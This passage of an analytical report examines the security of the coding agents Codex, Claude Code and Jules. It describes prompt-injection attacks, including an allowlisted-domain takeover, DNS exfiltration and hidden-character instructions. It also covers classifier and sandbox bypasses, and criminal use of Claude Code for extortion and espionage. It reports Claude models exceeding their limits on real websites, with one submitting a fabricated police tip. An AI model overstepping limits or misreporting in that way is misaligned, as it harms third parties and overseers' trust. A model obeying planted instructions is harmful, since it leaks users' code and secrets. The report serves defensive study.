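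The change had a clear practical benefit, because without a connection codex-1 couldn't look up documentation or fetch a missing package. The note OpenAI added to its launch post gives no reason for the change and only refers readers to the changelog and documentation. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* quotes the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who warned of "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks carefully.

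OpenAI's guide *Agent internet access* describes the controls. Access is off by default, and users turn it on separately for each environment, the saved setup that Codex uses for a project. They then choose an allowlist, which can start empty, start from a preset called "Common dependencies", or include the whole internet. Users can also restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information. This blocks request types that send or change information, such as POST.

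The preset had 71 domains in June 2025, and a copy of the guide from May 2026 still lists 71. Most of them distribute software, but the list also includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, and an attacker could have an account with any of those three. Willison thought OpenAI's approach looked sensible but pointed out that any of the 71 domains might offer a way to leak data. A weakness in the list became public in August 2025. Restricting the request types helps, but an agent can still put stolen data in the web address of a GET request.

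#### What happened to the protections in the addendum

OpenAI's May addendum listed the network block as a protection against harmful requests, coding mistakes and prompt injection. Unrestricted access removes that protection. A user who gets past the refusals and monitors can use Codex against someone else's website. A coding mistake can flood a real server with requests. A hidden instruction can make Codex leak the repository, along with any keys the user entered as environment variables.

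A short allowlist preserves part of the protection, because Codex can't attack or send data to a server it can't reach. The container still keeps Codex away from the user's own computer. The model's training, OpenAI's monitors and the user's review also still apply, but they now have more to guard against. In OpenAI's tests, 2% of prompt injections fooled codex-1. Before June, those injections would have had no direct way to send anything out during a task. With network access on, they do, and Codex can also encounter more attacks on the web pages it opens.

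In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks Codex to fix a bug described in an issue, which is a report or request posted on a project's GitHub page. The issue contains an instruction to run a command that sends the project's latest commit to a stranger's server. On most public projects, anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have revised the addendum or published new tests with the change. A copy of the addendum's web page (OpenAI, 2025) saved in June 2026 still has the original date and describes a container "with no internet access". That remained true of the default setting, but the page left out an option that removed one of the main protections it described. OpenAI next published a prompt injection score for Codex in September 2025, for a different model, GPT-5-Codex.

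In the guide itself, OpenAI warns more frankly that network access can lead to prompt injection, stolen code or secrets, malware and licensing problems, and it recommends allowing only the domains and request types a task needs. Google published nothing nearly as clear about Jules, which had an open connection from the start. Network access in Codex is optional, and users who leave the setting alone are no worse off. Turning it on makes the agent more capable but removes the one protection that worked even when an attack had fooled the model.

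### Claude Code: approval fatigue and the sandbox

Anthropic had a different problem. Claude Code's launch design depended on developers reading permission prompts, but there is good evidence that many stopped paying attention to them because of approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of prompts. That figure is weak evidence that users weren't checking commands, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

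Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so 13.6% may understate how often real developers would refuse. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

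#### Limits on files and the network

In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox that replaces many of these prompts with fixed limits. It uses operating system features, so the limits apply to every command Claude Code runs and any program those commands start, unlike the launch version's ban on named commands such as curl.

Inside the sandbox, commands can change files only in the project folder. All network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes requests on to the internet. The proxy checks each domain against the developer's list, and the developer has to approve any domain that isn't on it.

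Commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt. Anthropic reported that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, though developers who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully. Anthropic also wrote that the sandbox leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". This is an overstatement, because a hijacked agent can still write a backdoor into the project folder or send data out through a domain the developer has allowed.

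Developers have to turn on the sandbox themselves. Without it, a command that a developer approves can still write anywhere the developer's account can, according to Anthropic's security documentation from November 2026.

#### Cloud sessions

Anthropic released Claude Code on the web together with the sandbox. The web version runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, much like Codex and Jules. Willison, who had early access, described it as effectively Claude Code with permission checks skipped, but inside Anthropic's container, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code*.

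Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials out of the virtual machine. The agent gets a temporary credential that works only with an Anthropic proxy, which checks each request and adds the real credential before forwarding the request to GitHub. A hijacked agent could misuse the connection during the session, but it couldn't steal the user's GitHub token.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, in a copy from July 2026, describes four levels of network access:

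- None
- Trusted, which allows package registries, GitHub and cloud companies' developer tools
- Custom, which uses the user's own allowlist
- Full, which allows any domain

Trusted is the default, so a new Claude Code cloud session has more network access than one in Codex and less than one in Jules. Under "None", the session still contacts Anthropic's model and can use GitHub through the proxy. It can also use any connectors (links to outside services) the user has enabled, because that traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

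Anthropic has since loosened one rule. In July 2026, the agent could push changes only to the branch it was working on, a separate line of development that doesn't affect the main version. By November, the proxy still refused to delete branches, but which branches a session could update depended on each repository's GitHub rules. If the owner hasn't set any such rules, the agent may be able to change the main version directly, without a pull request for anyone to review.

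### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the developer

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions for the developer. Anthropic aimed it at people who wanted to leave the agent working and might otherwise have turned off permission checks.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files in the project folder without one, because the developer can review those edits in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier unless a narrower rule already allows them.

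Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete several from the team's shared repository. The classifier should block the deletion, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude Code then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the developer for approval.

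The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence whether the classifier approves an action, and text that an attacker hides in a file or web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

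#### The published error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block uncertain cases. The second applies more careful reasoning to whatever the first flagged.

| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allows an action beyond what the user authorised | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
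| Allows an attempt to leak data | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets through about three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would have brought back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

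Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the developer as having agreed to it. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reads each one.

An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found much worse results. Across 128 scenarios in which the user's authorisation was deliberately ambiguous, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Such ambiguity is presumably rare in everyday work, so the 81% figure doesn't describe ordinary use, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But edits are exempt on the assumption that a developer can undo them in time, which may not be true if a file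 controls a running service.

#### From preview to default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In March, it had recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and in late October Anthropic still said it would email their administrators before changing the default.

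Anthropic's main evidence was an experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. This is a strong argument against relying on tired people to review permission prompts. However, the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, and the classifier is known to be weak at judging what the user has agreed to. An attentive developer has an advantage in making that judgment because they know what they meant.

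Anthropic also hired outside testers. Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks skipped, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models, and the result is weak evidence that auto mode adds protection. Automatic review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the installable version of Codex, where it reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

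These changes let Claude Code do more on a developer's computer without asking for approval, while the tools that restrict what it can access remain optional. Developers get fewer interruptions and an automated reviewer that doesn't tire, but they lose the routine chance to stop a command before it runs. That chance was valuable to the careful minority but, judging by the experiment, of little use to other developers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

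Anthropic released the sandbox, cloud sessions and auto mode as research previews, months after removing that label from Claude Code itself. Cloud sessions still had the label in July 2026. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't use it for auto mode, which is now the default. The sandbox's status is less clear, because Anthropic's November documentation omits the label for both the sandbox and cloud sessions.

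### Jules: fewer points at which a person has to act

Google's changes to Jules mostly made it easier to run unattended. In June 2025, Google's *Jules now listens to GitHub issues* (2025) announced that adding the label "jules" to an issue would start a task. Strangers can usually open issues on a public project but can't label them, so someone on the project normally still decides whether Jules should act. But that person may only skim the issue first, so a stranger's text could reach the agent with little review. OpenAI had warned about this route three weeks earlier, and Jules's internet connection was always on.

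At launch, Jules approved its own plan if the user didn't respond in time. In August 2025, Google added Interactive Plan, in which Jules asks questions and refines the plan with the user, but users had to choose it from a menu. Google later added a second agent that reviews and improves auto-approved plans before any code runs (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Google reported that this reduced task failures by 9.5%, which suggests better plans, but it didn't report how many unsafe plans the agent caught.

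A month later, Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026) announced that Jules could keep working after opening a pull request. If automated checks on GitHub fail, Jules reads the error, tries to fix it and resubmits the change, and it can repeat this without human intervention. Users can also have Jules commit under their names, which could make it harder for a colleague to tell later that an agent wrote the code.

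From 8 August 2025, Google let Jules search the web on its own initiative, which exposed it to more text from strangers. Google's changelog from May to late August lists no new limit on network access. The closest thing to a restriction was on connections with outside services. Google picked the first services itself and checked that each requested only the permissions it needed, according to Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements.

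As Jules's access widened, users could hand over a whole job, from the bug report to a pull request that passed its checks, but they had fewer chances to notice problems. Europa Press reported that Google plans to bring remote background tasks to Antigravity, so some of this design may outlast Jules.

### Default settings then and now

The table uses the latest settings that each company documented in 2026. The Codex settings date from May, and the settings for Claude Code's cloud sessions date from July. The Jules settings predate Google's announcement of the closure on 29 October.

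| Agent and setting | Default at launch | Default in late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: network while the model works | Off, with no way to turn it on | Off, but users can turn it on for each environment | Configurable |
| Claude Code: approval | The developer approves edits and commands | On most plans, a classifier checks commands, and edits to project files go ahead | Wider |
| Claude Code: network on the developer's computer | The computer's connection, with curl and some other commands blocked | The computer's connection, with a classifier checking web requests and an optional sandbox | Configurable |
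| Claude Code: network in cloud sessions | Not available | Allowlist of package registries, GitHub and developer tools | New and configurable |
| Jules: network | On | On | None |
| Jules: plan approval | Automatic if the user doesn't respond | Automatic, after review by a second agent | More automated checking |
| Jules: what starts work | A user's request in Jules | A request, a label on a GitHub issue, or a failed check on Jules's own pull request | Wider |

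## Which of the predicted harms occurred in use?

OpenAI's addendum warned of four risks in May 2025: harmful requests, coding mistakes, false claims of completion and prompt injection. Criminal misuse has since done the clearest damage; one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. Security researchers hijacked all three agents through prompt injection, but only in their own test projects, and they identified no victims in their reports. Coding mistakes were common and mostly ordinary. The best-documented cases of a model overstepping its instructions come from Anthropic's own tests and internal use.

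### Prompt injection

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report on a flaw in an AI tool almost every day. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarised the first 15 and noted that every attack began with a model reading untrusted text. Five of the reports were about Codex, Claude Code and Jules.

| Agent | Weakness | Reported to the company | Status in mid-August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
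| Codex | The preset allowlist included a domain where anyone can rent a server | 10 June 2025 | OpenAI had closed the report without changing the list |
| Claude Code | Commands that needed no approval could leak data | 26 May 2025 | Fixed on 6 June |
| Jules | It could send out files before showing a plan | 21 May 2025 | Not fully fixed |
| Jules | Its open connection let an attacker take over the virtual machine | 1 June 2025 | Google had closed the report as a known issue |
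| Jules | It obeyed text that people couldn't see | 26 May 2025 | Not fixed |

The Codex attack depended on azure.com, one of the domains in OpenAI's "Common Dependencies" allowlist. Microsoft Azure customers can rent servers whose addresses end in azure.com. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how Rehberger rented one, put instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Codex to investigate the issue. Codex followed the instructions and connected to his server, which gave him remote control of the container and let him read its environment variables.

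OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as "Not Applicable" on the day he sent it. The company had some grounds, since internet access was off by default and its guide warned about this kind of attack. Rehberger praised both. But a user who limits access to a short list of software suppliers presumably expects to be safer than with the whole internet, and the list still included azure.com in May 2026. At launch, Codex had no internet connection during tasks, which would have stopped the takeover.

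The Claude Code flaw was in the permission system. The agent asked before running most shell commands but ran a short list of supposedly safe ones without asking. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, four of these commands could look up internet addresses. A lookup sends a little text to whoever runs the domain, and that text can include a password or key. Rehberger planted instructions in a source file, and Claude Code read a key from the project and sent it out without asking for permission.

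He had found the weak commands by giving the list to Claude and asking which ones an attacker could abuse. Claude refused his first, direct attempts to make it leak the key but complied when he disguised the request. The model's training therefore gave some protection but did not make up for the missing prompt.

Anthropic rated the flaw high severity and fixed it in 11 days. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and lists every version before 1.0.4 as affected, which would include the whole research preview. Anthropic's development container might not have protected users, because its firewall allows address lookups.

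#### Jules and its unread plans

Rehberger first reported problems with Jules on 21 May 2025, the day after the public beta opened. In one test, he asked Jules to look at a GitHub issue that contained instructions from an imagined attacker. According to Embrace The Red, Jules read a source file and sent all of it to Rehberger's server before proposing a plan, so the user's review of the plan could not have prevented the leak.

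In another test, the malicious steps did appear in the plan, but Jules approved its own plan after the usual delay. It then downloaded and ran a program that gave Rehberger control of the virtual machine. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* adds that Jules proposed a plan only at the start of a session and carried out later requests in the same conversation without a new one. Google closed this report on 13 June, saying its team was already tracking the problem, and didn't answer Rehberger's questions about when it would act.

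The hidden-text attack is harder for a user to avoid because it uses characters that don't appear on screen. Gemini models can read these characters and may treat them as instructions. Rehberger's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, shows an issue whose visible text contains only a request for a harmless code comment. Jules also added a function that the visible text didn't mention, then compiled and ran the result.

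A careful project member could read all the visible text in this issue before labelling it for Jules and see nothing wrong. The extra steps from the hidden text appeared in the plan, where anyone who opened it in time could see them, and the model didn't follow the hidden text on every attempt.

Rehberger had reported the underlying Gemini flaw in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. He found that it became more serious with Gemini 2.5, because the more capable model followed hidden instructions more often. He repeated the attack on 15 August 2025, nine days after Google had taken Jules out of beta.

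Willison thought a company could fix most of the unfixed flaws in Rehberger's series only by making its tool much less useful. That fits these agents fairly well. Anthropic lost little by asking developers to approve an occasional address lookup, whereas a closed network would have stopped Jules from fetching packages and documentation. It explains the Codex list less well, since few projects need every server on azure.com. Rehberger recommended that Google copy OpenAI and block internet access by default, but Jules still had it on by default in 2026.

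#### Did anyone use these attacks?

Rehberger's posts describe tests on his own projects, not attacks on other people. They show what an attacker could have done without access to the companies' systems. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a user whose agent leaks a key may still get a working bug fix and have no reason to check for a leak.

Criminals use prompt injection against other agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among the methods of opportunistic hackers and names OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as one target.

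OpenAI and Anthropic had explicitly warned of prompt injection, and Google had hinted at it. Of the three launch designs, only Codex's would have stopped the data leaks that Rehberger demonstrated, but it couldn't keep a backdoor out of the diff.

### Later flaws in Claude Code

Most of the major flaws that researchers have published since then concern Claude Code. It runs on developers' computers, where researchers can take it apart more easily than a service in OpenAI's or Google's cloud, so it isn't necessarily the least secure of the three.

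In Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, two researchers at the security company Check Point examined a settings file that Claude Code reads from the repository. The file lets a team share one configuration, but anyone who can commit to the project can change it. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, and the researchers found three ways in which that question failed to protect them:

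- The settings could include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points. These ran as soon as the developer agreed to trust the folder, and the question hadn't mentioned them. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025, five weeks after the report.
- The settings could approve connections to outside tools on the developer's behalf. The commands that started those tools ran before the developer could even read the question. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025, within three weeks.
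- The settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. Claude Code then sent the developer's Anthropic access key there before the developer had answered. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025, after two months.

In these attacks, ordinary software read the file and ran the commands, so they would have worked even against a model that resisted every prompt injection. They also affected people who had only downloaded a project to look at it. One weakness came from hooks, which Anthropic had added after launch and which were still new in July 2025.

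A stolen key could give an attacker more than the victim's unused credit. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a key gave them access to files that other members of the victim's team had stored with Anthropic. A stolen key can also hide an attacker's identity. In a separate case, Anthropic found that a criminal had used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Guan's *Second Time, Same Sandbox* reports two flaws in the built-in sandbox that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, both of which let programs get around its network limits. In the earlier one, a setting meant to block all connections allowed all of them. In the later one, two parts of the software read the same address differently, so a program inside the sandbox could reach a blocked server if the allowlist had an entry covering a whole family of addresses. An attacker would first need to run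 code inside the sandbox, but the sandbox is meant to contain such code. The developers most affected were probably cautious ones, since they had to turn the sandbox on themselves.

Anthropic made a mistake similar to the one in OpenAI's allowlist. Claude Code's web tool could open any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the developer. An attacker could therefore set up a page there to collect stolen data. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* dates the flaw from version 0.2.54, one version after Anthropic added the web tool, until version 2.1.163. Red Hat's *Claude Code* (2026) records it in June 2026 with a medium rating. The flaw had apparently been present since the research preview, more than a year earlier. In both cases, the company had approved a whole domain because programmers commonly used it, although strangers controlled some of the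 pages or servers on it.

In 2026, researchers were still finding ways to run unauthorised commands through Claude Code. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes three more such flaws, which the company found itself. The company sells security products, so its label "CI/CD Nightmare" (CI/CD is the automated testing and release of software) may overstate their importance.

### Criminal misuse

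Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data rather than lock the victims' files, as ransomware usually does, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more. Anthropic didn't report how many victims paid.

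Claude Code took part in nearly every stage:

1. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses.
2. It helped the criminal break in, collect passwords and move through the victims' networks.
3. It wrote malware disguised as Microsoft programs, and suggested new disguises when security software caught the old ones.
4. It sorted the stolen records, which included medical information, bank details and social security numbers.
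5. It studied the victims' finances, suggested ransom amounts and wrote the notes.

The criminal put standing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, which Anthropic had designed to hold a project's coding conventions. In the file, the criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester. This lie is hard for a model to detect because real testers use many of the same techniques and also work from written instructions.

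Anthropic's accounts differ on how much of the work Claude did. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic's report describes a larger role for the criminal, who supplied the preferred methods and the rules for choosing targets, while Claude Code decided how to enter networks and which data to take. Anthropic didn't estimate how much of the work each did.

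Outsiders can't easily check this account, because Anthropic holds the conversation records and has withheld the victims' names. The examples in the report are simulations, not the original text. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its model is capable and that its investigators catch criminals. These are reasons to be cautious about how the report divides the work between the attacker and the model, but much weaker reasons to doubt that the attacks happened, since a company gains little by falsely reporting that its product was used against 17 victims.

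#### Would the launch protections have helped?

OpenAI had named malware requests as a risk of Codex. Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking ability before launch, but by the summer of 2025 Claude Code was running newer models.

Claude Code's permission prompts didn't help in this case because they protect a developer from the agent, and here the user was the criminal. One of Anthropic's simulated examples also indicates that the user had turned them off. The remaining safeguards were the model's refusals, which didn't stop the operation, and Anthropic's account monitoring, which caught the criminal only after many organisations had been exposed.

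The Codex launch container would have been much less useful for these attacks because it had no internet connection, so the agent couldn't have scanned or entered anyone's network. Jules had an open connection and would have depended on refusals and monitoring, as Claude Code did.

Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and shared technical details with partners. It didn't announce any new limit on what Claude Code could access. Such a limit would be hard to enforce on a computer the attacker controls.

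#### From one criminal to many groups

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out highly autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated. People chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and in most cases AI agents directly carried out or coordinated the attack. Free software now reproduces much of the setup, so attackers no longer have to build it.

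The clearest case involving Claude Code is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic linked to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

The group automated its phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access to their accounts. AI workflows registered web domains, sent the emails and watched for victims, while the human operator mainly adjusted the Claude Code instructions behind those workflows. Other agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware and, if it had, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, so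 this rewriting could remove much of the benefit of each detection.

Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, which used hotel guest Wi-Fi to deliver malware. The report supports Anthropic's description of the technique, but it doesn't show how much of the operation Claude performed.

Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters also used Claude. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly all the work. All the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against such use.

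Anthropic chose these cases because they were new or notable, so they don't show how common misuse is. They also cover only Claude, so they don't show whether criminals used Codex or Jules more or less often than Claude.

### Mistakes in ordinary work

The best evidence about everyday coding comes from public pull requests on GitHub. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between 24 February and 30 April 2025, all during the research preview. They found these by searching for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". They compared them with 567 pull requests that the same developers had made in the same projects without the agent.

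| Measure | With Claude Code | Without Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged requests that needed no revision | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median lines added at first | 48 | 24 |
| Included work on tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |

Claude Code's work did fairly well, though projects rejected 16.2% of its pull requests, compared with 9.0% of the others, a statistically significant difference. When a pull request needed revising, the amount of extra work was similar in both groups. The study's design controls for possible differences in skill between developers who use agents and those who don't.

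Researchers examined some of the merged Claude Code pull requests that had needed revision and found that 47.7% had a bug fixed during revision. If that share holds for all revised requests, developers fixed a bug in about one in five of the requests they merged. That is a high rate for an agent that people might leave to work alone, but it also shows that review caught some of the errors.

#### Why projects said no

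Watanabe and colleagues examined all 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. Eleven were rejected in favor of another solution, five existed only to trigger automated checks, three were too large to review and three were out of date. Only one was rejected for introducing a bug or breaking something. Its reviewer complained that the code had "some hallucinations" and broke the user interface. Another developer withdrew a pull request because they couldn't tell whether Claude's output was right.

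The researchers concluded that most rejections came from the circumstances of the project, not from flaws in the code. The evidence for this is weak because 59 of the 92 rejected requests had no explanation. Maintainers may close a bad change without saying why, so faulty code could account for anywhere from one rejection to dozens.

#### Comparing Codex and Claude Code

Larger studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code but not Jules. The version described in *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Google's count of the code that Jules users shared doesn't measure how much of it projects accepted.

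*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 7,156 pull requests from AIDev that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. Projects accepted 77.9% of the requests from Codex and 71.9% from Claude Code. The Claude Code figure comes from only 139 requests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 79% and includes the Codex rate.

The 83.8% in Watanabe's study covers both requests that attracted comments and requests that developers merged without discussion. Those that attract comments are probably more difficult or more controversial, so the difference from that figure doesn't mean that Claude Code got worse.

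In other studies, the ranking of the agents seems to depend on the period and the sample. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that Codex had the highest acceptance rate for most types of task, while Claude Code averaged 66%. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude Code's pull requests were more likely to be merged than those from Codex, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Claude Code's merge rate was higher in the last quarter of the study than in the first, while Codex had its lowest rate in the last quarter.

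Results also vary with the type of work. Codex's acceptance rate reached 92% for documentation, and agents in general did better on maintenance than on bug fixes and new features. An agent given easier jobs can therefore look better than one given harder ones.

#### Accepted code can still be wrong

None of these acceptance rates measures whether the code was correct. A change that works in testing may still leave a customer database open to strangers, and the flaw might go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

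Many agent pull requests also received little visible review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that, of 33,596 such requests in repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, 39.7% drew a comment or review from another account and 24.2% received a formal review. Codex and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them. That developer may have checked the code first without leaving a trace, but GitHub often shows no sign that a second person did.

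OpenAI had listed coding mistakes as a risk. The temporary machines that Codex and Jules used could limit some damage during a task, but nothing in the launch designs could stop a faulty change from reaching customers after someone merged it. To learn how often that happened, researchers would have to follow merged code for months and count later repairs, or have experts inspect a random sample.

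### False reports and overstepping

Everyday use provides much less evidence about agents misreporting their work. Developers who believe a false report have no reason to complain, and those who catch it often just ask the agent to try again.

Anthropic has published monitoring figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that it gave to a limited group of users. According to hugobowne in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000 of the model's responses, and attempts to get around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

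These rates are low, but an agent can produce hundreds of responses in one long task. If a task takes 200 responses and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such an attempt, about 2% of such tasks would include at least one. The true rate may be far lower, since Anthropic gave only an upper limit. But a monitor can count only what it detects, and a plausible false claim that a test has passed is harder to detect than an attempt to open a blocked file.

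#### What Claude did on real websites

The most detailed account of overstepping is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It covers Claude models that Anthropic was testing or using internally, with access to real websites. No attacker had told the models to misbehave. Anthropic grouped the behaviour into four types:

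- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in Claude's own web tool

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the page's form. The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

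According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out forms in general. The false tip was therefore partly due to a gap in the instructions, though a person would probably have known without being told that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong.

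The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October, more than two months later, and called the delay "unacceptable". In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". If the website had passed the tip on, detectives could have spent time looking for a person who didn't exist.

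Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. This looks related to the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also appeared mostly after the model had failed several times.

Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than incidents it had disclosed in July and September, when Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It thought such attacks were unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to hack anything, and noted that the models never tried to hide what they had done. Persistence is harder to attribute to unusual instructions, because coding agents often run into missing permissions, blocked pages and failing tests.

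#### What the launch documents had anticipated

OpenAI's addendum had covered false claims of completion and accidental damage to outside systems. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included an early example of persistence, the hacking test in which the model searched the whole machine for the answer. Google had published no comparable warning about Jules.

Container and network limits can't stop an agent from describing its work falsely, but overstepping on websites is easier to prevent. Codex at launch couldn't have reached the police form. Claude Code would normally have asked before running a command to contact the site, which would have helped a developer who was still reading the prompts. Jules could have submitted the form without asking.

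Anthropic has told the White House and the agencies involved about the cases that affected government websites, and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. OpenAI placed much the same restriction on Codex at launch.

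## Did the safety frameworks assess the agents or only their models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a safety framework in force when they released their coding agents, and each applied it to the model inside the agent. None of the frameworks set a standard for an agent's permissions, sandbox or network access.

This was partly because OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A leaked payment key or a deleted repository does far less harm than that. Safety policies of this kind also usually relied on capability thresholds. Every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used them, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies.

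### What triggered an assessment?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force when Claude Code launched in February 2025, dates from the previous October. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed. A model met that description in either of two cases:

- It performed much better on automated tests in risky areas, by an amount equivalent to four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.
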